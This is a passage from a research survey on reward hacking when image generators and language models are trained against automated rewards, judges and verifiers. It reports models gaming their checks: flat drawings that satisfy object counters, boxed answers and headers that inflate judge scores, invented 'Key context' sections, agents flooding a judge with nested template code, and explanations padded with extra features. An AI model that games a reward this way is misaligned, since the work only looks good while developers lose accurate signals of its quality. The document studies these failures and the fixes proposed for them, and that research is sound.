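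The researchers' solution was to train a reward model partly on posters. Trained on 100,000 general picture comparisons alone, the model chose the better poster in only 34.1% of test pairs made by stronger generators, which is worse than guessing. Adding 70,000 poster comparisons raised this to 85.0%. In a user study, people preferred posters from a generator trained with this reward to those from all the alternatives. The reward has its own errors, though. AI models labelled the poster comparisons, and when four people checked 1,000 of the labels, at least three disagreed with the label in 10.7% of cases. *PosterReward* also notes that the method needs two model runs per score, which makes it slower than a standard reward model.

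*SenseNova-U1.5* instead starts training with only an OCR reward. In the final stage, text prompts get only the OCR reward and other prompts get only an aesthetic reward, so the reward on text prompts doesn't penalize damage to the rest of the picture.

#### Counting objects

GenEval is a benchmark with short prompts such as "A photo of two trains". An object detector finds the objects in the picture, and a program checks their number, colours and positions. Liu and colleagues turned these checks into a reward. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the requested number, so a picture of three trains instead of two earns 0.5.

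When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on this task with Flow-GRPO, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.89 and the pictures became almost flat drawings. UnifiedReward's rating for prompt match rose too, from 3.30 to 3.45. The prompts mention hardly anything except the objects, so a picture could lose its background and texture and still include every object named. The prompts also ask for a photo, but the detector doesn't check whether the picture looks like one.

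Wang and colleagues left the prompt match rating out of the corrected score for this task because it increased along with the hacking. Without that rating, the corrected score rose from 0.46 to 0.48 and then returned to 0.46. Such a correction depends heavily on someone already knowing what has gone wrong.

The generator did learn to count. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts with two to four objects, and its accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Their drift penalty prevented most of the loss of quality. The versions trained with and without the penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it.

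A similar problem occurs in 3D generation. The survey of reward hacking by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes objects with several front faces, known as the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. The reward model judges flat images, so a face can look right from each side even though the whole object is impossible.

### Defects common to all the rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator from DeepSeek, with four of them:

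- HPS, a model of human preferences, which led to vivid and oversaturated colours
- an object detector, which led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects
- a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt, which had much the same effect as the detector
- HPS and the detector together, which gave steadier gains but still produced unrealistic colours

All four also produced artifacts, meaning visible defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicate limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

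To see why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with artifacts. They counted a reward as right when it scored the clean picture higher, and half right when it gave a tie. By this measure, HPS had an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The detector's accuracy was 58%, but it tied on 143 of the pairs. Training on such a reward does little to discourage artifacts, and may even encourage them if distorted objects are easier to produce or detect.

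Hong and colleagues then built an additional reward, ArtifactReward. It uses a model that can interpret pictures, prompted with a question about whether an image contains artifacts. The score is the probability the model assigns to "no". An automatic procedure refined the prompt's wording using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs.

Adding it to HPS training raised the realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 on a benchmark that GPT-4o grades. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less vivid. With the detector reward, both scores rose. Realism improved with every reward the researchers tried and with a larger version of Janus-Pro.

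These grades come from a model rather than people, and they don't show a uniform decline. HPS training alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 on the smaller Janus-Pro, despite the artifacts, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 on the larger one. ArtifactReward still gets about a fifth of the pairs wrong, and longer training could exploit those errors.

### Updating the reward

Mao and colleagues tried to correct the reward during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts with PickScore, another model of human preferences, and a set of high-quality reference pictures. If the generator's pictures begin to outscore the reference pictures on average, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains PickScore to score the reference pictures higher and the generated ones lower.

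The generator reached almost the same PickScore as with Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82, both on the original scale). Human evaluators preferred its pictures for quality in 70.0% of comparisons.

This approach doesn't work for an OCR reward, which follows a fixed rule and gives no gradient for retraining. Mao and colleagues left the OCR program unchanged and added a second term:

reward = λ × OCR score + (1 − λ) × similarity to a reference picture

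The weight λ is between 0 and 1. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common form, measures the similarity. A picture with perfect lettering and an empty background now gets a lower score if the reference picture has a detailed scene. The OCR score was 0.91, the same as with Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred the new pictures for aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons.

Even so, Mao and colleagues found that training with the OCR reward made the generator's pictures slightly less attractive. The reference pictures also came from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so the reward favours whatever Qwen-Image tends to produce.

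The researchers also replaced the OCR reward with one based only on a visual model that learned to tell reference pictures from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the resulting images to the untrained generator's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. The OCR score rose only from 0.59 to 0.69, however, so accurate text still seems to need a reward that checks the text.

### Larger reward models

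A larger reward model may miss less. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each model compares a new picture with a reference picture for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new one is better. On preference tests outside the models' training data, the smallest model was right 69.1% of the time and the largest 80.9%.

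Generators trained with the larger models also did better with people. Human evaluators checked whether pictures showed the main elements of the prompt, and gave these scores out of 100:

| Generator | Before training | 1-billion reward model | 26-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 84.8 |

Wu and colleagues go further and say that large reward models solve reward hacking. Their main evidence is that rewards still varied late in training with the largest reward model, but almost stopped varying with the smallest ones. Uniformly high rewards can mean that a generator has converged on one formula that always scores well. But continued variation doesn't establish that the highest-scoring pictures are the best ones, and a larger model may just spread its scores more widely.

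The human ratings are stronger evidence of improvement, but they measure only how well an image matches its prompt. Raters would probably give a lower score to a map that had turned into a banner, but might not to a photo that had turned into a flat drawing of the right objects.

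## Rigid formats and formatting that stands in for content

Training against a verifier changes the layout of text as well as pictures. A program may need a certain layout to find the answer, so models learn to put a box around the final result. Headings and bullet points can raise a judge's grade even when the answer stays the same, though they don't help a program find it.

### How an answer extractor works

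A response to a mathematics problem may run to several pages, while the answer key holds a single number or letter. A program called an answer extractor finds the part of the response to compare with the key. The verifier also removes differences in notation before comparing the two, as Xin explains in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026).

Extractors look for the answer in different parts of a response. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, copied several from public code. Two of them read only the last \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. Another reads the box but also accepts letters in the text. A fourth requires a line that starts with "Answer:".

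One of Lyu's examples is a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", which is right. But an extractor that reads only boxed answers found no box, so the response scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning put B in a box and scored 1.

Training on scores like these would teach the policy to use the box whether or not its physics improved. This is accommodation unless the prompt included an instruction to use a box, in which case the box is part of the task, like writing letters separately on a form that will be scanned.

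### How often correct answers fail

Verifiers can also reject correct boxed answers because of their format. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, counting only the kinds of notation each one claims to handle. For one popular verifier in its default setting, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Adding a full stop after a correct expression was enough to make it reject the answer. Real responses contain these variations in different proportions, so the figures show which variations verifiers handle poorly, but not how often verifiers fail in training.

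*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on model-written responses. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They rejected 22% on the hardest of four mathematics datasets, and one of them rejected 53% on a general science dataset. Rules can fail to recognize equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

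*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 boxed responses that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these rejected responses were correct. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by layout and notation. At one stage of training, the verifier found no correct response to 50% of the prompts, while the language models found none for 35%. The policy learned nothing from the additional prompts the verifier failed, because every response to them scored zero.

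One remedy is to have a small language model re-examine every answer the rules rejected. When Huang and colleagues did this, the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. But some models used this way accept nonsense, and a policy can learn to produce it. Yu and colleagues limit this risk by having a model extract the value from the response and a program compare it with the correct answer. They hide the correct answer from the model, which might otherwise copy it.

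### How much of a reported gain is format

Models differ widely in how often they put an answer where a program can find it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser failed on 97.6% of the responses that a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model gave to a set of science questions, but on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. A model whose answers the parser usually misses can score much higher after training just by putting them where the parser looks.

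Some researchers have estimated this effect by rewarding format alone. Shao and colleagues (2025), whose result Lyu cites, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for producing a box, regardless of its contents. Accuracy on 500 competition problems rose by 13.8 points, about half as much as with a reward for correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports an improvement of about 29% on the same benchmark from a format reward, though a reward for correct answers still did better. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), a reward for confidence usually beat a format reward but sometimes only equalled it. A format reward is an imperfect control, because learning a layout may also change how a model works through a problem.

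Lyu avoided that difficulty by leaving the responses alone and scoring them twice. The first score came from an extractor in common use. The second came from a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. Then

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor

On 500 science questions, one model's accuracy rose by 30.6 points after training when measured with a box-only extractor. The gain was 9.8 points when the fixed extractor was used on the same responses, so format accounted for the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the total. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, compared before and after training on mathematics, the average reported gain on multiple-choice questions from other subjects was 22.5 points. With the fixed extractor it was 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. That share was 77% when language models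 read the responses instead.

That result depends heavily on the models and the extractor. All four pairs come from one family of releases. The box-only extractor gave 30.6 points, while the one that also accepts letters in the text gave 1.0 on the same responses. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, the format share was about 2%, plus or minus roughly 20 points. On open-ended mathematics, where the models already boxed nearly every answer before training, box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. Lyu also used new prompts, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to any published score.

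*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics and rewarded correct answers only after the marker "####". The model's score under that rule rose by 64.3 points. When people checked which answer each response in a small sample committed to, the rise in correct answers was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted. With so small a sample, the true change could be anywhere from a 27-point loss to a 30-point gain, but even a 30-point gain is less than half the reported rise. When the researchers dropped the marker from the reward, the average gain over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

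Longer training can improve accuracy as well as format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small Qwen model's internal features, recurring patterns of activity that the researchers could link to particular kinds of text. Training mostly strengthened features related to layout, such as step breaks and answer delimiters, and about 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. When the researchers later continued training for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of responses had the required tags.

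Training a model to use one answer format can also make it less likely to use another on request. Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to box its answers, then asked it to use the "####" marker instead. Before training, the model had complied 95% of the time. In four of five runs, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and most of the responses without the marker had a box. In the fifth run, the rate rose slightly. Software that looks for the marker would find no answer in the responses without it.

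A model can also produce the marker and put the wrong answer after it. When the researchers gave harder problems to a model trained to use "####", 67 of 500 responses had the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the marker. In one, the model derived −50 but wrote 50 after the marker, possibly because the school problems it was trained on rarely have negative answers.

### Length and markdown bias

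An extractor ignores headings and bullet points outside the answer, but a judge or reward model reads the whole response, so this formatting can affect the score.

Length was one of the first such biases researchers studied. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that longer responses tended to win in the human comparisons used to train reward models, so these models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues (2024) proposed length-controlled win rates. Their method fits a statistical model to a judge's choices, with the difference in length as one factor, then calculates how often each system would win if that difference were zero. This makes a leaderboard fairer, but a policy trained on the uncorrected judge is still rewarded for writing more.

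Later studies rewrote responses to change one feature at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. Other pairs compared a response with a padded version of itself. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first kind, minus the share in which it chose the second.

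| Judge | Markdown over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Length bias no longer runs in the same direction for every judge, since Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. Markdown bias still does, and it was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama. These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Judges from a newer model family showed a related weakness in Wahi's (2026) field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. They gave too much credit to code with descriptive names and tidy comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

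### A training run that exploited formatting

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy trained against a judge with this kind of bias. The study compared four reward mixtures on each of four models, for a total of 16 runs. One run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one article. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, using a long grading prompt from OpenAI, and the response earned a reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for anything else.

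Little happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, it rose from about 5% to 95%. None of the other 15 runs did this.

Su then searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. The model had therefore learned essentially no new facts. Five repeat gradings gave almost identical results, which rules out random error in the judge. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

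On HotpotQA, 59% of this run's responses had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Sections labelled "Key context", with invented content, appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% in other runs. The responses were also longer and had more bullet points and bold type.

#### The reformatting test

To test whether the layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullets to existing responses without changing the answers, and had the same judge regrade them. Su repeated the test with a second reformatting model, labelled GPT-5 (o3).

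| Responses | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA, mixed rewards | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA-only reward | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA, before training | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA, mixed rewards | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA-only reward | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

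Each response is compared with a reformatted version of itself. The question, the reference answer and the judge stay the same, as does the response's own answer if the reformatting worked as intended, so any consistent change in the score must come from the new layout. Comparing two models' scores can't separate format from content in this way, because the models may give different answers. For models that had not learned the trick, reformatting raised acceptance by 7 to 17 points.

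GPT-4o was the least biased judge in Soumik's comparison, and was nearly neutral when choosing between two responses. It was more biased when grading a single response against a reference.

A language model did the rewriting for this test and may have changed the wording or added facts along with the headers, and Su reports no check for this. The test also only added formatting, while removing the headers from the trained model's responses would have shown more directly how much they raised its score. Reformatting raised the untrained model's score on SimpleQA to 20.0% at most, well short of the trained model's 31.3%, so something else probably helped the trained model too, perhaps the invented context. Su argues that reformatting barely helped the trained model because its layout already suited the judge. That fits three of the four results, but in the fourth, reformatting raised the trained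 model's score by 10 points.

The test also cannot show why only one run in 16 found the exploit. Su later switched to a five-line prompt that instructs the grader to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the behaviour since. But the behaviour occurred only once with the old prompt, so its absence since then is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem.

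### Code that overwhelmed a judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained at Meta that produced text in a form no reader would want, unlike headers and bullets, which at least look like good writing. In the Gaia2 benchmark, AI agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference sequence, using exact checks for items such as email identifiers and a judge for free text.

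In search tasks, the verifier assesses only the agent's final message to the user, so the result depends largely on the judge. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agents learned to fill that message with strings of increasingly complex code. One task asked which contact the user had the most scheduled events with. The agent's message had a bold heading introducing the answer, followed by a long series of nested template commands, but it never named a contact. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the message.

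In later experiments, adding the same style check to every task stopped the exploit. The researchers give no figures for how common the exploit was. They tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. But those runs came from agents attempting the benchmark rather than from policies trained against the verifier, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the verifier would remain in further training.

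### Help or show

Structure may help readers a good deal, and a judge's preference for it is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds that benefit. Readers can check numbered steps one at a time, and a boxed answer is as easy for a person to find as for a program. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when one of two responses in a reward model's training data had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Reward models and people disagreed about structure in only about 15% of the rewritten pairs, the lowest rate among the five features studied. Since the models nearly always chose the list, people must usually have chosen it too.

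Soumik found a weaker human preference for markdown. Two annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The result is tentative because it rests on only 30 pairs, but it is compatible with the other one, since people can prefer structure while most judges prefer it more strongly.

Corrections therefore need to be compared with human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature loses. Across all five features, the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. *SteerRM* (2026) instead suppresses a reward model's internal features that respond to markdown, to shrink the difference in score between formatted and plain versions. Eliminating that difference would overcorrect if readers find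 the formatted version more useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a similar point about length, since people often want the detail that makes an answer longer.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adjusts a judge's scores for its measured sensitivity to formatting, and the new scores have an 81% correlation with the original ranking. The correlation shows how much of the original ranking the adjustment preserved, but not whether what it removed was the effect of formatting.

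Preference votes can't show whether formatting helps readers, because people may like the look of a response without understanding it any better. A stronger test would give people the same responses, some of them wrong, in two layouts and record how quickly and accurately they tell right from wrong. If formatting helps, readers should accept more of the correct responses without accepting more of the wrong ones, but if it only makes responses look better, they should accept more of both.

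Su's figures allow a rough version of this test for the judge. Before training, 12 of the model's 150 SimpleQA responses contained the reference answer. After GPT-4o added headers and bullets to them, the judge accepted 26, so at least 14 of the accepted responses had originally lacked the reference answer.

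## Long proofs and padded explanations

Training against a verifier can change how much a model writes. A mathematician who reads "the other case is similar" usually fills in the missing argument easily. A grading model that can't fill it in will treat the line as a gap and deduct marks, so training favours proofs that write the other case out in full. A verifier that only checks whether certain points are present also rewards length, because mentioning another point can raise the score but never lower it.

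Suppose a sound proof leaves five routine steps to the reader, and the grader can fill in each one 90% of the time. It then accepts the proof only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Writing out the five steps removes that risk, so the longer version scores higher on average even if a mathematician finds the two equally convincing. Lengthening a sound proof to suit the grader is accommodation. Suppose instead that a rubric lists ten points that a good answer should mention, and the policy can't see the list. Its safest strategy is to mention everything that might be on the list, and if it earns credit for points that are false or irrelevant, it is exploiting the rubric. Answers can get longer in both cases because neither score rewards brevity.

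### Proofs marked by a grading model

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs and then used its grades to train a proof writer. The grader gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

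The grader learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. The grader could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate.

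The proof writer also has to grade its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

where the self-assessment score depends on whether the model predicts the right grade and describes real flaws. A proof with omitted details and an accurate self-assessment earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62, and filling in the details raises that to 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaw, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

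With a large amount of computation per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained grader. Shao and colleagues' account of the training gives no figures for how the proofs' length or style changed. They say that an earlier DeepSeek model, which they used to collect proofs for the grader, wrote concise but error-prone proofs until they prompted it to revise them for completeness and rigour.

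Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, report changes in length, but for the whole response, including the reasoning before the proof. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with up to 7 points for intermediate results, a list of claims that earn nothing, and specific deductions. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied the scheme during training.

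When reinforcement learning began from the base model, responses became noticeably longer. In the final recipe, the researchers first trained the model to imitate responses from DeepSeekMath-V2. These examples had at most 45,000 tokens, but the model's own responses often ran to hundreds of thousands, especially on failed attempts, as it repeated itself or wandered. Reinforcement learning then made the responses shorter. One likely reason is that about 60% of them hit the length limit early in this stage, and a response cut off before the proof is finished can't earn many marks. Training against a grader can therefore lengthen or shorten responses, depending on where the model starts.

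An experienced reader on the team examined a sample of the proofs and found them well structured, explicit and easy to follow. The larger model Nomos-1 wrote more concise proofs, which could be elegant but made mistakes harder to spot. Explicit proofs may therefore help people as well as graders. However, the style may have come from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 rather than from the grader's rewards. On one of the two proof benchmarks, imitation alone raised the score from 20.4% to 39.5%. Reinforcement learning added only half a point on that benchmark, but more than 11 points on the other.

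The same reader found no clear reward hacking. Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the benchmark, sometimes gave slightly higher scores than the reader, but the two disagreed substantially on only one problem. QED-Nano's proof of that problem was a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. The model tends to use heavy calculation in geometry, which Qu and colleagues think probably reflects the kind of reasoning that current training rewards.

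Changes in length can also come from the training algorithm. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained proof graders whose reward depended only on the verdict. Early in training, approvals were much shorter than rejections, which have to locate an error. Giving every response the same total weight reinforced short, superficial approvals, while giving every token the same weight led the graders to write increasingly long and repetitive analyses. A 60:40 mixture of the two schemes kept the length stable. These results concern the graders' analyses rather than proofs, but they show why longer outputs alone don't prove that a verifier rewards length.

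### What proof graders learn

A grader may reward explicit writing because it has learned what a careful proof looks like. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. They tested it on recent competition proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers.

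A grader's precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct solutions that it accepts.

| Grader | Proof precision | Proof recall | Final-answer precision | Final-answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Default prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Stricter prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

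Training more than doubled the grader's precision on proofs, but precision on final answers rose by only about 2 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. A strict grader should reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument, so the low recall on final answers isn't necessarily a fault. But a solution with the wrong answer is always wrong, and such solutions made up almost as large a share of the grader's approvals after training as before.

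Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the grader learned to recognise faults of style, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold for acceptance, rather than to follow the mathematics more closely. They did not test this directly, but their table offers some support, since a stricter prompt produced nearly the same results without training.

The training data may have encouraged such shortcuts. On test proofs from the same collection, a rule that ignored the argument was right 65% of the time, which was better than GPT-4.1. It accepted a proof only if the problem didn't mention a triangle and the proof contained a row of three hyphens. This worked because language models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI models that wrote more of the correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections. A model trained to write proofs for a grader that relies on such shortcuts could score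 higher by adding dividers and phrases that sound like justifications.

More varied training examples may help. Yang and colleagues trained graders on more than 20,000 proofs from several sources, including reference solutions in which a language model had filled in deleted steps. The largest grader's accuracy on their own test set rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

Polished proofs with hidden errors are still difficult for models to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, into reference solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. Agreement between the two experts was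 0.76. With a reference solution and marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 under the ordinary grading methods. Without those materials, the best score was 0.53.

In a closer comparison of four models, three overmarked proofs by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points in a single grading, and the fourth undermarked them by 0.7. Ospanov and colleagues also had the models argue for each possible grade and then judge the arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 under majority voting to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking from 1.4 points to 0.3, but the method needs a reference solution. They did not train a proof writer against any of these graders, but their results suggest that a writer trained this way would often lose too few points for a subtle error in a proof that looks complete.

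### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An author who would otherwise write "the other case is similar" must write out that case or have the software's automation construct it. The resulting proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but someone who trusts the checker doesn't need to follow every step.

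The reader does need to know that the formal statement means what its author intended. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A language model translates a question into such conditions, and Z3 checks them. If the task states that every blocked request came from an intern, and the model writes that every intern's request was blocked, Z3 can give a valid result about the wrong rule.

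To show that a claim follows from some assumptions, the model uses Z3 to check that the assumptions can all be true together and that adding the claim's negation makes this impossible. Without the first check, contradictory assumptions would make any claim appear to follow.

Ganguly and colleagues trained models on runs that reached the right answer with a program that was executable, non-trivial and based on the problem. The smallest model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. Comparing answers with a key can expose a bad translation of the problem, but a new theorem has no answer key, so someone has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

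### Explanations that cite too much

Most explanations have no formal checker, so it is hard to measure how far a verifier's score departs from the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which a program can compute the truth exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Ten features describe each case, such as the user's role, the level of authentication and whether the action involves personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one.

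A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal reason if no feature can be removed without losing that property. The exact reward compares the features an explanation cites with these minimal reasons:

precision = share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason

recall = largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

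reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) − penalties

The penalties apply to explanations that run too long or state the wrong decision.

In a typical explanation from late in a hacked run, the model wrote that the rules had blocked an intern with no authentication, read-only scope and two prior violations from emailing personal data and credentials to a public website. Only three of these eight features decided the case, so precision was 3/8 and recall was 1. The true reward was 0.55, but the run's verifier gave the explanation 1.00.

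#### Seven ways to weaken the verifier

The researchers weakened the exact verifier in seven ways:

- the outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision
- the sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features settle the decision
- the recall-only verifier drops precision from the exact reward
- the noisy verifier randomly changes which features count as cited
- the coarse verifier can't distinguish features within a group
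- the outdated verifier lacks one of the access rules
- the judge uses a language model to identify the cited features

Before training, they gave each verifier pairs of test explanations with different true rewards and measured its selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every output without affecting training. The table shows the true reward on 96 cases under access rules that the model hadn't trained on. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

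| Verifier | Selection error | Average scoring error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
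| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The model's reward started at 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised it to an average of 0.871. In one run under the sufficiency verifier, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The verifier can't detect padding, because adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The recall-only verifier, which also can't detect padding, produced the same behaviour.

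A developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding, because word counts fell from 65 to 57 and from 68 to 58 in the two sufficiency runs, much as they did in the runs with the exact reward. The prompt specified two to four sentences, so the model had little room to write more and instead packed more features into each sentence.

The other verifiers failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the outcome-only verifier gave whole groups the same score and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Noise weakened the training signal. At the 15% setting, each feature had a 15% chance of being miscounted, which altered the list of cited features in about 80% of explanations, a much heavier corruption than the 15% error rates in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. The noisy verifier at least scored the model it had trained too low, while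 the sufficiency verifier gave near-perfect scores to a model that had become worse.

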